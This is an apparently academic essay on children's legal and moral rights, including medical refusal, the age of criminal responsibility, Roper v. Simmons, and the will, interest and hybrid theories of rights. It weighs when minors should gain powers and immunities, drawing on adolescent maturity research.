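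In his evidence, J said he believed that receiving blood would harm him spiritually for the rest of his life. Someone who shares that belief will not accept that a transfusion keeps his options open, because a transfusion, like death, can't be undone. A judge can answer that a patient can change his mind later only if he survives, but this gives no weight to the spiritual harm J expected.

The philosopher John Harris called it "palpable nonsense" to treat consent and refusal differently. According to Hawkins and Curtice, he argued that understanding what it means to accept a treatment requires understanding what it means to go without it. A girl who understands enough to consent therefore understands enough to refuse. If adults will treat her whether or not she agrees, they are getting her acquiescence, not her consent.

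Gilmore and Herring reply that refusing all treatment is different from refusing one treatment while being willing to accept another. A patient who refuses everything must think about other, graver matters, including her own death and its effect on her family. A girl who understands a course of tablets well enough to accept it may not understand what would happen if she took nothing. Harris is therefore too quick to infer the ability to refuse all treatment from the ability to accept one.

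This reply supports a stricter test of competence for grave refusals, but not a court's power to overrule someone who passes it. Mr Justice Cobb found that J fully understood the consequences of refusing blood and had reached his view independently of his parents, yet the judge would still have had the power to overrule him. To justify that power, a defender of the rule has to argue that preserving a minor's life can matter more than respecting even a competent decision. This paternalism may be right, but evidence about how well teenagers reason can't establish that alone.

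The evidence on adolescents' competence to make decisions is mixed. Hawkins and Curtice cite a 1982 study in which fourteen-year-olds did about as well as adults on tests of legal competence, and say that later research has not overturned it. But adolescents' decisions in real situations depend more on feelings and on other people. They have a better chance of reasoning well about surgery if they decide over several weeks with a doctor's help, although a patient who has just learned that she might die is unlikely to be calm.

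The power to consent is also useful to a patient without a final power to refuse, so it isn't hollow, as critics charge. Under *Gillick*, a doctor can rely on a fifteen-year-old girl's consent alone to give her contraception that her mother forbids. Most refusals stand too, because nobody asks a court to overrule them, as when a boy refuses treatment for acne. But the power is of little use to a patient who refuses life-saving treatment that her doctors and parents agree on, which is exactly the situation in which Harris thinks her decision should count.

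A legislature could give minors immunity from court-ordered medical treatment that they refuse. In Manitoba, Canada, patients aged sixteen or over have this immunity if they understand the relevant information and the likely consequences. In England, the Court of Appeal said in 2021 that any such change is for Parliament to make.

### The age of criminal responsibility

Children in England gain the final say over their medical treatment at eighteen, but they lose another immunity, from criminal conviction, at ten. Under section 50 of the Children and Young Persons Act 1933, no child under ten can be guilty of an offence. A court therefore has no power to convict a nine-year-old, however serious the act and however well the child understood it.

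The rule can also affect other people's criminal liability. In *Walters v Lunt* (1951), a couple kept a tricycle that their seven-year-old son had taken. The age of criminal responsibility was then eight, so the boy had not committed theft, and the court held that his parents could not be guilty of receiving stolen goods. The father in *R v Whitehouse* later escaped conviction similarly, because his daughter would have committed no crime.

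A young child's immunity from conviction and punishment leaves many of his other duties and liabilities in place. A boy who is too young to be convicted of stealing a tricycle still owes its owner a duty to give it back. English civil law sets no minimum age for being sued, although a court deciding whether a child was careless compares him with others of the same age. A family court can also take a young child into care if he is out of control and likely to come to serious harm.

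The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the main treaty on children's rights, recommended a minimum age of criminal responsibility of at least fourteen in its *General Comment No. 24* (2019). It gave fourteen as the most common minimum worldwide and commended countries that had chosen fifteen or sixteen. It argued that the parts of the brain needed for abstract reasoning are still developing at twelve and thirteen, so children of that age are unlikely to understand the effects of their actions or follow a criminal trial. The recommendation does not bind the United Kingdom. Scotland raised its minimum from eight to twelve in 2021, while England has kept ten since 1963.

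English children used to lose this protection more gradually. Until Parliament abolished it in 1998, a version of the presumption that Blackstone described covered children from ten to thirteen, and a court could convict them only if they knew they were doing wrong. The Committee does not recommend bringing it back, because it found that such presumptions leave too much to the courts' discretion and lead to discrimination. It wants a single age with no exceptions for serious crimes.

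Lord Scarman thought fixed ages artificial for medical consent, whereas the Committee thinks individual assessment of criminal responsibility unsafe. Both can be right, because a mistaken assessment has different consequences in each case. If a doctor wrongly judges a girl competent to consent to having her arm set, she gets treatment she probably needed anyway, but a court that wrongly judges a boy of eleven responsible for a crime convicts a child who may not have understood what he did.

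Defenders of the English age say that children of ten know the difference between mischief and serious wrongdoing. They often cite the murder of James Bulger, a two-year-old, in 1993 by two boys of ten. If those boys had been a year younger, no court could have convicted them. Under a higher minimum age, the state could still have held them in secure accommodation for their own welfare or to protect others, but there would have been no verdict, and its power to hold them as children would have ended at eighteen. For most offences by ten-year-olds, which are much less serious, these are weak reasons to prosecute. Knowing that something is wrong is also a lower standard than being able to follow a trial. (Ten looks low beside the voting age as well, though the two may call for different abilities.)

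### *Roper v. Simmons*

A person can keep an immunity from one punishment after becoming liable to others. Christopher Simmons was seventeen when he murdered Shirley Crook in Missouri. He had told his friends that they could get away with it because they were minors. A jury convicted him and recommended death. In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court held five to four that the Constitution forbids the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of eighteen. Until then, states could execute people for crimes committed at sixteen or seventeen.

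Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, argued that adolescents differ from adults in three ways. They are less mature and more reckless, more open to pressure from others, and less settled in character. He reasoned that a terrible crime at seventeen is therefore weaker evidence that the offender is beyond reform. Justice O'Connor objected that some seventeen-year-olds are as mature as adults, and that juries could take youth into account case by case. Kennedy answered that the brutality of a murder might lead a jury to ignore the offender's youth even when it should count.

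His answer is persuasive because wrongly executing an immature offender is worse than wrongly sparing a mature one. Cowden favours individual assessment where a fixed age could seriously harm someone it misclassifies. Here, individual assessment could lead to the execution of some immature offenders. A fixed age spares a few unusually mature offenders from execution, but they still face a severe sentence, which for Simmons was life imprisonment without parole.

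Justice Scalia, who also dissented, pointed out that the American Psychological Association had told the Court in an earlier case that adolescents were mature enough to decide about abortion without their parents. In this case it argued that they were too immature to face execution. The research that Hawkins and Curtice describe partly reconciles the two positions. A girl deciding about an abortion can take advice and think it over, whereas a boy committing a crime is often with friends and acting on impulse. The second description fits Simmons poorly because he planned his crime in advance.

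Simmons was twenty-eight when the Court decided his case, but he kept the immunity because it depends on his age when he committed the crime. Similarly, an English child who steals at nine cannot be prosecuted for that theft after turning ten. Reaching the age limit ends a person's immunity only for what he does from then on.

People gain some entitlements as they grow up and lose others, so in some respects an adult has less protection than a child. In most American states, a person who turns eighteen gains the final say over his own medical treatment. If his state has the death penalty, he also loses his immunity from execution for any murder he commits from then on.

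## Whether a protection the holder cannot waive is a right

A girl of ten can't release her parents from their duty to feed her, or an employer from his duty not to hire her. Hardly anyone doubts that these duties exist, but philosophers disagree about whether the girl holds matching rights. Hohfeld paired every claim with a duty, but Sreenivasan (2005) points out in *A Hybrid Theory of Claim-Rights* that Hohfeld gave no way to work out who holds the claim when we know only who has the duty.

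To illustrate the problem, Kramer imagines a country that places two duties on John, a well-paid citizen. John must pay each of his parents $5,000 a year, and he must report them to a surveillance agency if they criticise the government. Both duties concern his parents, but he owes only the first to them, and a theory of rights has to explain why.

### Rights as control

On the will theory, also known as the choice theory, a person has a right if she controls somebody else's duty. H. L. A. Hart, its best-known defender, called a person with full control a "small-scale sovereign" and described the three powers she has. She can waive the duty in advance, decide whether to enforce it after a breach, and waive any compensation. For example, if a neighbour has contracted to trim a householder's hedge, the householder can release him from the duty, sue him if he doesn't do it, or decline the compensation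 he owes.

The theory makes clear what it means to owe a duty to someone. It also gives the word "right" a meaning that talk of duties does not already cover. According to Giesinger, Hart thought that if a right were merely the counterpart of a duty, we could say everything that mattered by talking about duties.

A baby controls nobody's duties, so on this theory she has no rights. Kramer lists others it excludes, including people with dementia, people in permanent comas and all animals. It would also exclude any AI system that could not control others' duties.

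Under the will theory, competent adults lack some rights too. A victim of crime can't release the criminal from his duty and usually doesn't decide whether to prosecute, so Hart denied that the criminal law gives her a right. Minimum-wage laws normally prevent workers from agreeing to less, because people desperate for a job would otherwise undercut everyone else. The will theory therefore implies that these workers have no right to the minimum wage.

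In Britain, a school-leaver of seventeen can't waive her forty-hour limit on weekly work, but at eighteen she gets a looser limit that she can waive. If a protection is a right only when its holder can waive it, the odd result is that she gains a right when her protection becomes weaker.

### Rights as protected interests

Under the interest theory, whether a person has a right depends on what the duty does for her. Joseph Raz held that she has a right if some aspect of her wellbeing is a sufficient reason for placing someone else under a duty. Kramer asks instead whether the duty inherently protects something that is normally good for a being like her. By that test, John owes his parents the duty to give them $5,000, because receiving money is normally good for them, but he does not owe them the duty to inform on them, because being informed on is not.

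A baby easily qualifies as a right-holder under either version. The usual objection is that too many other people do too. In Sreenivasan's example, you promise your brother that you will pay your sister £100, which she will spend on her child. The child benefits if you keep your promise, but few people would say that you owe the duty to the child. Age rules raise the same difficulty. When a tobacconist refuses to serve a fifteen-year-old boy, his mother benefits, and so perhaps do taxpayers, who would otherwise pay for his treatment later.

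Raz's version can exclude them, because the mother's peace of mind is probably not enough by itself to justify the tobacconist's duty. But it has trouble with duties that are weightier than any one holder's interest. A journalist may care only a little about keeping her sources secret, while the public has a great deal to lose if reporters can't protect them. Raz let the public's interest add weight to the journalist's right, because protecting her serves the public. Sreenivasan objects that this treats her as a means of serving other people's interests. The objection matters less for most children's protections, because a child's own interest in being fed, or in being safe from sexual contact, is enough by itself to justify the duty.

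### MacCormick's test case

In 1976, the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick used the case of children to decide between the two theories. He argued that every child has a right from birth to nurture and care. Since the will theory implies that young children have no such right, he concluded that it must be false. He thought anyone who denied the child's right would be showing "moral blindness".

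The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a will theorist can reverse the same argument and conclude that, since the will theory is true, young children have no rights. Carl Wellman did so for infants' moral rights, in a passage that Gheaus quotes. Another will theorist, Nigel Simmonds, saw this as a merit of the theory. In his view, adults care about very small children's welfare regardless of what the children choose, and some of the adults' duties come to depend on the child's will only later, so a theory that gives children rights at that later point reflects a real change.

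Kramer rejects the will theory but concedes that MacCormick's objection assumes what it is meant to prove. He offers another argument that doesn't rely on convictions about children. Hart's sovereign is supposed to have both a power to cancel the duty and a power to keep it in force. But a power in Hohfeld's sense changes somebody's position, and a person who leaves a duty alone changes nothing. Very few people have the power to keep a duty in force. Churchill College, Cambridge, is an exception. It has to block its private road at least once a year to preserve the public's duty not to use it as a thoroughfare, so its porters put out traffic cones every Christmas Day. If rights required both powers, hardly any adult would have a right. A will theorist can answer that the power to cancel is enough, as long as the holder may choose not to use it. Kramer thinks such modest versions give up what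 made the will theory distinctive, but the change seems small.

Supporters of the will theory who deny that babies have rights can still believe in strict duties to look after them. They can also say that the matching rights belong to the adults best placed to protect the child. Hillel Steiner asked whether it mattered who held these rights, the child or the adults.

Vallentyne (2003), in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing*, gives two reasons for thinking that adults owe these duties to the child. Someone who injures a child by breaching a duty owes compensation to the child. And if adults owed these duties only to one another, they could cancel them by all agreeing to release each other, which they plainly can't. The second reason is a serious problem for Steiner's suggestion that adults hold the right. If no adult can release another from the duty not to harm a baby, then adults lack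 the control that the will theory requires, so they don't hold the right either.

Steiner also held that children are at their parents' disposal until majority, because their parents made them. Giesinger thinks that views like this explain why people are afraid to deny that children have rights. But the will theory doesn't imply Steiner's view, and most will theorists could consistently reject it.

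The other way to answer MacCormick is to let somebody else exercise the control. Hart allowed for this in a footnote, and Hamish Ross has since developed the idea. The right would belong to the child throughout, although her parents or guardians would exercise it at first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several difficulties with having representatives choose for a child. Someone has to select the representatives, and someone has to hold them to their task. They must also choose as the child would if she could, and nobody can know what a baby would choose. If they did what was best for her instead, they would be protecting her interests, as the rival interest theory recommends. Scottish law avoids this difficulty by telling parents to act in the child's interests, so its proxies fit the interest theory better than Hart's theory.

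Proxies also do not solve the problem when nobody can waive the duty, as with an adult's duty not to have sex with a girl of twelve. Her parents could sue for damages in her name after a breach, so they would still have some of the control Hart describes. They have no comparable control over the tobacconist's duty, which public authorities enforce.

### When lacking the power serves the holder

Sreenivasan thinks that each theory's main objection to the other succeeds, and he combines the two theories. In the simplest version of his hybrid theory, a person has a right if she has the power to waive the other party's duty, or if she lacks that power because lacking it is better for her on balance.

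Nobody can waive an adult's right not to be enslaved, and most people think that makes the right stronger. Simmonds tried to fit such rights into the will theory by pointing out that someone who can't waive a duty in advance may still be able to sue over a breach, and so keeps some control. Sreenivasan replies that the theory still gets the right's strength wrong, because if a right consists in control, taking away part of that control must weaken it.

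The hybrid theory also avoids the problem raised by your promise to your brother that you would give your sister's child £100. Your brother has a right because he can release you from the promise. The child has no right, because she can't release you and that power wasn't withheld for her own good.

Sreenivasan then refines the theory to allow for proxies, so that a person has a right if the control that she and any representative have over the duty matches, by design, the control that would be best for her. A mother who can consent to her baby's operation has that power for the baby's sake, so the right is still the baby's. On a will theory without proxies, a surgeon who operated without permission would wrong the mother, not the baby.

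Sreenivasan introduces the problem of incompetence with the example of an adult in a coma and discusses children in a footnote, because he expects more disagreement about them. His theory nevertheless fits the age of sexual consent well. The law denies a girl of fifteen the power to waive in order to protect her, and grants it at sixteen on the assumption that she is now better off with it. She holds a right at both ages, though for different reasons.

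Tobacco is harder to classify, because the answer depends on why Parliament gives customers no power to release the shopkeeper. If the reason is to protect a boy of fifteen from his own choices, the boy has a right that the shopkeeper not sell to him. Where the law also has public aims, Sreenivasan would ask which reason would prevail if they conflicted. A woman born in 2009 might, at thirty, be better off deciding for herself, while the benefit to public health still justified the ban. The shopkeeper would then owe her no duty, though he may have owed her one under the same statute when she was fifteen.

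A legislature that protects people too much is a more awkward case. Suppose it set the age of consent at twenty-five. A woman of twenty-three would be better off with the power to consent, so her lack of it would not match her interests, and on the hybrid theory she would have no right corresponding to the unconditional duty not to have sex with her. One can accept that the rule restricts her without giving her a right. This is easier to accept if, as in England, people also have a separate duty not to have sex with her without her agreement, because she could waive that duty and would hold a right under it.

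Frydrych (2019), in *What Is the Will Theory of Rights?*, argues that such hybrids are versions of the interest theory. This has some merit, since Sreenivasan's final test refers only to the holder's interests. But his test is whether controlling the duty is in her interests, whereas the interest theory's test is whether the duty itself protects her. The examples of the sister's child and the £100 show that the two tests can give different results.

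### Brennan's gradual replacement

In *Children's Choices or Children's Interests*, Brennan (2002) argues that a young child's rights protect her interests, but that as she grows up and becomes able to choose for herself, they come to protect her choices, including those that are bad for her.

The case of J, the Jehovah's Witness, fits this description, because once he turned eighteen a judge could no longer ask whether refusing blood was in his best interests.

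Sreenivasan gives a competent adult the power to waive because having it is good for her. Brennan doubts that welfare can justify respect for choices and, according to Giesinger, grounds it in something other than interests. Harry Brighouse disagrees with Brennan, holding that freedom to choose is itself part of a person's welfare. The hardest case for Brighouse is a fatal refusal of treatment. He could say that adults do better overall under a rule that lets them decide, but that is little consolation to the patient who dies under it. Brennan doesn't need to claim that the rule benefits that patient.

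It is less clear that one right replaces another. Vallentyne holds a similar view to Brennan's, and his example of a four-year-old shows what replacement would involve. On his account, a surgeon who performs the most beneficial operation on her against her will does not violate her right to bodily security, but one who performs a pointless operation does, even if she agrees. For an adult, whether an operation violates the right depends on her consent. The child's claim therefore has different exceptions from the adult's, and the adult's claim replaces it as she grows up.

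As a child grows up, English law mostly keeps the same claim and changes who can waive it. Outside emergencies, good results alone don't excuse a surgeon who operates on a four-year-old without permission. Vallentyne's account may still be right about morality, where it explains why parents must not agree to a pointless operation. A statute usually transfers each power on a single day, so the change Brennan calls "gradual" is gradual in law only because different powers are transferred on different days.

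### Cowden's further condition

Interest theorists generally think that a child can have rights despite her incompetence. Cowden agrees, but argues that incompetence limits which rights the child has, because an interest justifies placing a duty on someone else only if the holder can realise the benefit.

Cowden's main example is a blind man who claims a right to have the light on, though it won't help him read the newspaper. If he shares the room with somebody who wants to sleep in the dark, the sleeper would have to give up the liberty to do so without any benefit to the blind man. Similarly, a newborn has no right to a job, because she couldn't do one. Cowden weighs the holder's interest, the holder's competence and the burden on the person who would have the duty.

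Realising a claim is different from enforcing it. A voter realises her claim by filling in a ballot paper and enforces it by going to court if officials turn her away. A baby can't enforce anything, but she can drink clean water and her body can use it, so she meets Cowden's condition for a claim to water. Nearly all babies can feel pain, so they meet the condition for a claim against torture. A baby who could not feel pain would need a different basis, such as bodily integrity, for a claim not to be pricked with needles, and Cowden allows for one.

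These results are sensible, but they depend on what "able to realise" means. If it means only that the person can benefit, interest theorists already accept the condition, because a duty that does nothing for her protects no interest of hers. If it means that she must be able to act, the condition excludes too much. Cowden says that someone confined to bed with a broken leg has too weak an interest in walking down the street to impose a duty on others not to stop her. But locking her front door for the month would seem to do her some wrong, if only because she might recover early.

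Even a blind man on a dark road has a strong interest in the street lights being on, because drivers can then see him. Babies likewise get most of their benefits through what other people can do. A car seat protects a newborn even though she can't fasten it or know what it is for.

Future abilities raise a further difficulty. Feinberg's baby loses her legs before she can walk, yet she plainly has a claim against the person who injures her. Cowden could base the claim on pain or bodily integrity, but that would leave out the decades of walking she has lost. Cowden does say that children may hold rights to develop competencies. If so, either some rights don't require a present ability to benefit, or the benefit includes becoming able to do things later.

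### What the disagreement changes

Giesinger observes that will theorists and interest theorists can defend the same duties towards children. A court order or a child protection budget could be the same under either theory. The table compares what the two theories imply about an adult's unconditional duty not to have sex with a girl of fifteen.

| Theory | Does she hold a right matching the duty? | What happens when she turns sixteen? |
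|---|---|---|
| Will theory, without proxies | No, because she can't control the duty | She acquires a right as she gains control |
| Interest theory | Yes, because the duty protects her | She keeps her right and gains a power to waive it |
| Sreenivasan's hybrid | Yes, if lacking the power is best for her | She keeps a right, now because having the power is best for her |
| Brennan's gradualism | Yes, a right that protects her interests | Her right comes to protect her choices |

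The theories may also differ on whom the adult wrongs. If he owes the duty to the girl, he wrongs her by breaching it. A will theorist who denies that she has a right can say that he acts wrongly, but finds it harder to say that he wrongs her in particular. Some philosophers think a person can be wronged without having held a right. Jonker (2017), in *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity*, examines their counterexamples and argues that wronging a person still means violating a right of theirs, provided we recognise that some rights are general or indefinite. If Jonker is correct, the will theorist can't say that the adult wrongs the girl while denying that she has a right.

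A child who holds a right can complain on her own account, even if an adult must speak for her. According to Giesinger, a child without a right can still point out, herself or through her representatives, that somebody has failed in a duty. English law goes further by letting a child sue through an adult, and the time limit for suing over a childhood injury does not normally begin to run until she is eighteen. A woman of nineteen can therefore claim damages for what somebody did to her at six. On the interest theory, she is enforcing a right she has had all along. A will theorist has to say that her representatives held the control for her until she was eighteen, or that the law then gave her a new right over an old injury.

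The theories also describe a change in the law differently. If Parliament let employers hire children of ten, an interest theorist would say that those children had lost a right. A strict will theorist would say that employers had gained a liberty but that the children had lost no right, because they could never have waived the employers' old duty not to hire them. Both could oppose the change because it would harm the children, but only the interest theorist could also object that it took away their right.

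## The order in which children's entitlements should come

Whichever theory of rights is correct, a legislature has to decide which entitlements to grant first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two principles. The first is that different rights may come at different ages, because marrying, opening a bank account and travelling alone require different amounts of understanding and independence. The second is that the order should be consistent. If we assume that children are able enough to hold one right, we should not refuse them another that requires the same ability or less.

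Campaigners often appeal to consistency. Before the United States lowered its voting age from twenty-one to eighteen in 1971, supporters of the change argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. Such arguments are hard to assess because they usually leave out a premise.

### The consistency argument

Let A be an entitlement that the law grants at some age, and B one that it withholds until later. In full, the argument is:

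1. People of that age have enough ability for A, so the law is right to grant it.
2. B needs no more ability than A.
3. Lack of ability is the only good reason to withhold B.
4. The law should therefore grant B at that age too.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. A critic of premise 1 can argue that the law granted A too early. Consistency is then a reason to raise the age for A. If lawmakers overestimated children when they granted A, that gives them no reason to overestimate children again.

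Premise 2 treats ability as a single scale. A girl of fourteen who sells clothes online may manage money better than many adults and still be easily talked into a dare. If A depends on the ability to manage money and B on the ability to resist pressure, neither needs more ability than the other. The premise also doesn't help when A is a claim or an immunity, since a baby can hold either.

Campaigners usually leave out premise 3, which is often false. *Growing with Rights* (2026), a report by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gives several reasons for age limits. For marriage, hazardous work, tobacco and armed conflict, the main reason is often that taking part is likely to harm the child, even if she is capable of it. A sixteen-year-old boy may understand what smoking does to the lungs as well as he understands his bank account, but that is no argument against a ban meant to keep him healthy.

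### Joining the army and refusing treatment

The encyclopedia's example is that it would make no sense to deny a young person the right to refuse medical treatment but let them choose to die in the armed services. English law comes close to this, because a girl can join the army at sixteen but a judge can override her refusal of treatment until she is eighteen.

A sixteen-year-old who enlists uses a power, because she takes on duties to obey orders, though recruits under eighteen need a parent's consent. When she refuses medical treatment, she has no immunity against a court authorising it. The nearest medical equivalent to enlisting is therefore consenting to treatment, which she can also do at sixteen.

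The risks differ as well. *Age is Arbitrary*, a discussion paper by the Child Rights International Network, notes that Britain does not routinely send recruits to war before eighteen and that they may leave the army before then. A sixteen-year-old who enlists can therefore usually leave before she risks dying in battle, whereas one who refuses blood during an operation might die that day. The comparison would be much stronger against a state that sent seventeen-year-olds to fight while overriding their medical refusals. An optional protocol to the main treaty on children's rights prohibits sending them to fight, although it lets states accept volunteers at sixteen.

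If the two rules still seem inconsistent, we could either make refusals final at sixteen or raise the enlistment age. CRIN favours an enlistment age of eighteen, citing evidence that the youngest and most disadvantaged recruits face a greater risk of lasting physical and mental health problems. Consistency alone is no reason to prefer either remedy, because it requires only that the two ages fit together.

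### Convicted at ten, voting at eighteen

An English court can convict a child of a crime from the age of ten, but she can't vote in a general election until she is eighteen. The government has said it will lower the voting age to sixteen. Critics say that a child who is mature enough to be punished is mature enough to vote.

At ten, a child loses her immunity from criminal conviction, whereas the vote is a power. The law can make a person liable to conviction whatever her abilities, and legislatures have at times done this to very young children. But convicting a child is fair only if she could understand that the act was wrong, could have stopped herself, and can follow the trial. We can repair the argument from criminal responsibility to the vote by comparing these abilities with the ones that voting needs.

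The repaired argument still does not support voting at ten, because knowing that stealing a bicycle is wrong takes less understanding than comparing two parties' tax plans. It better supports raising the age of criminal responsibility. Young people often offend on impulse and in company, while a voter has weeks to decide. If self-control matures later than reasoning, people should get the vote before they bear full criminal responsibility, which is the reverse of the English order. A defender of the English rule can answer that courts expect less of a ten-year-old and sentence her more lightly. That is reasonable, but it implies that she is not yet fully responsible.

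### Responsibilities without the matching entitlements

UNICEF describes children who carry adult burdens without the entitlements adults in the same position have. Some are allowed to work but can't take an employer to court. Thousands of boys fought in Ethiopia's civil war, and the peace talks afterwards largely ignored them. "They want us only for fighting," said a seventeen-year-old from the Amhara region. In many rural areas of Kenya, traditional law prevents children from inheriting property, so adult relatives can seize an orphan's home.

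These complaints resemble the consistency argument but don't depend on comparing abilities. A child can own a house or be owed wages whatever her abilities, as long as somebody can sue for her. The boy from Amhara objected that adults had made him bear the burdens of the war and then given him no say in the peace. The American slogan about fighting and voting had the same basis, since many eighteen-year-old soldiers were conscripts. Being conscripted could show that a soldier was owed a say, but hardly that he was wise enough to vote, because conscription is a liability and requires no judgement from him.

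### The maturity gap

Psychologists have tested whether self-control matures later than reasoning. American courts had relied on research conducted mostly in the United States and other Western countries. To see whether its findings held elsewhere, Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity*, studied 5,227 people aged ten to thirty in eleven countries. They measured cognitive capacity, which supports logical thinking, and psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations.

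On average, cognitive capacity reached adult levels at about sixteen, while psychosocial maturity did so only after eighteen. Icenogle and colleagues called this difference a maturity gap and argued for a lower legal age where reasoning matters most and a higher one where self-restraint plays a large part. According to *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context*, researchers had earlier found the same pattern in more than 900 people of the same ages.

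The eleven-country study compared people of different ages at one time and did not follow anyone as they grew up, so some of the differences between teenagers and thirty-year-olds could come from belonging to different generations. The results are also averages, and the average adult is a demanding standard because the law lets adults who reason much less well than average vote and make contracts. Many people under sixteen probably reason as well as some adults whose competence nobody questions.

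Later work complicates the figure of sixteen. In *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged eight to thirty-five to examine executive function, the abilities people use to plan, hold information in mind and suppress automatic responses. Executive function improved quickly between ten and fifteen and more slowly until eighteen, then settled at adult levels between eighteen and twenty.

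In *A Longitudinal Study of Adolescent-to-Young Adult Executive Function Development in Seven Countries*, Folker, Bertrand and colleagues (2025) followed 1,093 young people from about ten to twenty-one. Average scores on all three tests rose up to seventeen, and improvement then slowed on two of them, although some places missed the last round because of the pandemic. Starting points and rates of improvement differed a good deal between places, with no consistent link to national income.

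Children of the same age also differed. The average score on a planning puzzle rose from 1.89 out of four at age ten to 2.37 at seventeen. This gain of about half a point was smaller than the standard deviation at either age, about 0.7. Some of this spread must be measurement error from using a short test, but it still makes age a poor guide to what a particular child can do.

Neither of these studies measured psychosocial maturity, so they don't test whether the gap exists. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* offers some evidence about psychosocial maturity. It followed more than a thousand young people from age eleven to twenty. Sensation-seeking peaked at fifteen, when self-regulation was at its lowest. Self-regulation had partly recovered by twenty, but its average was still lower than at eleven. Few people would conclude that eleven-year-olds are readier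 to drive than twenty-year-olds, so a self-regulation score can't set a legal age by itself.

Reasoning and restraint are also hard to separate completely. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* links weaker working memory to acting without thinking, but not to seeking excitement. *Neurodevelopmental justice* adds that individuals vary widely and that differences in brain development do not translate directly into differences in behaviour.

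The evidence moderately supports letting people make deliberate decisions before the law holds them fully responsible for impulsive conduct. It supports this order better than it supports sixteen and eighteen as the exact ages. The psychologist Laurence Steinberg, who co-wrote the eleven-country study, calls the settings for deliberate decisions "cold" and those for impulsive conduct "hot". CRIN gives voting as an example of a cold decision and driving after drinking as an example of a hot one.

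Many legal categories include both deliberate and hurried decisions, since people plan some crimes in advance and decide about some operations in an ambulance. A legislature can sometimes give a young person time to reconsider a decision instead of forbidding it, for instance by letting a sixteen-year-old sign a contract that takes effect only after two weeks.

### A default order

Hohfeld's distinctions suggest a rough order for granting entitlements. Claims to care and protection come at birth. Limited liberties and powers follow as the child becomes able to use them, and immunity from having her choices overridden comes last.

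Children need protection most when they are least able to look after themselves. Liberties and powers allow them to make mistakes, so it is sensible to start with those where mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, letting a child buy a comic before a car, for example. UNICEF gives the example of learner drivers, whom many countries allow on the road before eighteen with lessons, a supervisor, visible plates and a test at the end. Someone who can overrule a young person can prevent or repair some of her mistakes. An immunity removes that safeguard, so a legislature needs more confidence in her before granting it.

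This order combines points about concepts, moral judgements and matters of fact.

| Step | What follows from the concepts | What needs a moral argument | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from birth | A baby can hold a claim | Whether her interests justify a duty on others | What harms children at each age |
| Limited liberties | The holder needs no ability | How much risk to accept, and to whom | How often young people hurt themselves or others |
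| Limited powers | The holder must be able to do whatever brings about the change | How much more understanding to require | When most people understand the decision |
| Immunity from override | A choice is final only if nobody else can change its effect | When to respect a choice despite its results | How well young people choose, compared with those who would overrule them |

People often forget that evidence of sixteen-year-olds' mistakes justifies overruling them only if parents or judges would make fewer or less serious ones.

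Children have some immunities from birth, so the order needs correcting. No parent can consent to sex on a girl's behalf, and no English court can convict her before she is ten. These immunities protect her from other people's powers without making any of her own choices final. Only an immunity that makes her choice final has to wait until her judgement develops.

The order also fails when children are in danger from the person who could overrule them. A boy whose father beats him can't rely on his father's permission to report it. CRIN therefore opposes any minimum age for making a complaint or seeking advice without parental consent. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child holds that adolescents of any age should have confidential medical counselling. In these cases, children should be able to act without a parental veto as soon as they can explain what is wrong, and others should be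 able to act for them before then.

Voting doesn't fit the order either. Nobody can set aside a foolish vote, so a legislature can't grant the power to vote without making its use final. It can limit which elections young people vote in, as Scotland and Wales do by letting people vote at sixteen for their own parliaments but not yet for Westminster. One voter's mistake also does little damage, which is a reason to grant this power earlier than other powers whose use nobody can override.

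Another difficulty is that competence may depend on practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some writers who want equal rights for children argue that adults keep children incapable by refusing them the chance to choose. But Laura Purdy argued in 1992 that children acquire the character they need for a good adult life only if adults control and discipline them first. Both claims are about cause and effect, and each may be right about different choices. A nine-year-old probably learns something from managing her pocket money, but probably not from leaving school. It therefore makes sense to grant a liberty slightly before the child can use it well when mistakes would do little harm.

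Adults can give weight to a child's wishes long before the law requires them to follow those wishes. CRIN describes a six-year-old British girl who had accepted two liver transplants but resisted a third through her body language and by refusing to eat or drink. The operation had a two per cent chance of success, and her parents and doctors accepted her decision. She had no immunity, because they could lawfully have overridden her refusal.

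The default order does not rank liberties against powers. The maturity gap gives some reason to grant powers that people use calmly, such as making a will, before liberties that are dangerous when people are excited, such as driving. England does the opposite, allowing people to drive at seventeen but not to make a will until eighteen.

### Three proposals for setting ages

CRIN accepts a minimum age only if it protects children who demonstrably need protection from significant harm, or if it sets a point after which the law presumes that children are capable, so that they no longer have to prove it. In Hohfeld's terms, the first justification usually supports a duty on other people or a disability in the child, while the second usually supports a power or an immunity from being overruled.

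The UN Committee gave its position on most of these ages in General Comment No. 20 (2016), its guidance on adolescence, and recommended an age of criminal responsibility in its later comment on youth justice. The table compares its recommendations with CRIN's.

| Issue | CRIN | UN Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal responsibility | 18 | At least 14, and preferably 15 or 16 |
| Joining the armed forces | 18 | 18 |
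| Marriage | Consider both age and capacity | 18 |
| Sexual consent | Consider both age and capacity | Each country sets an age, but should avoid criminalising willing partners of similar age |
| Medical treatment | The child's capacity decides | A fixed age, and earlier for a child who shows that she understands |

CRIN would also have no minimum age for voting. Under its proposals, a seventeen-year-old could help elect the government but could not be guilty of burglary, which is inconsistent if both ages should follow ability. CRIN can reply that a minimum age of criminal responsibility protects children from the criminal courts, while a minimum voting age protects nobody. English law already treats some adults similarly, since a man with severe dementia keeps his vote but may be unfit to stand trial.

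The reply has some merit, but it does not show that criminal responsibility must wait until eighteen. The Committee's lower age would also protect younger children, and a separate youth court can give older children some protection.

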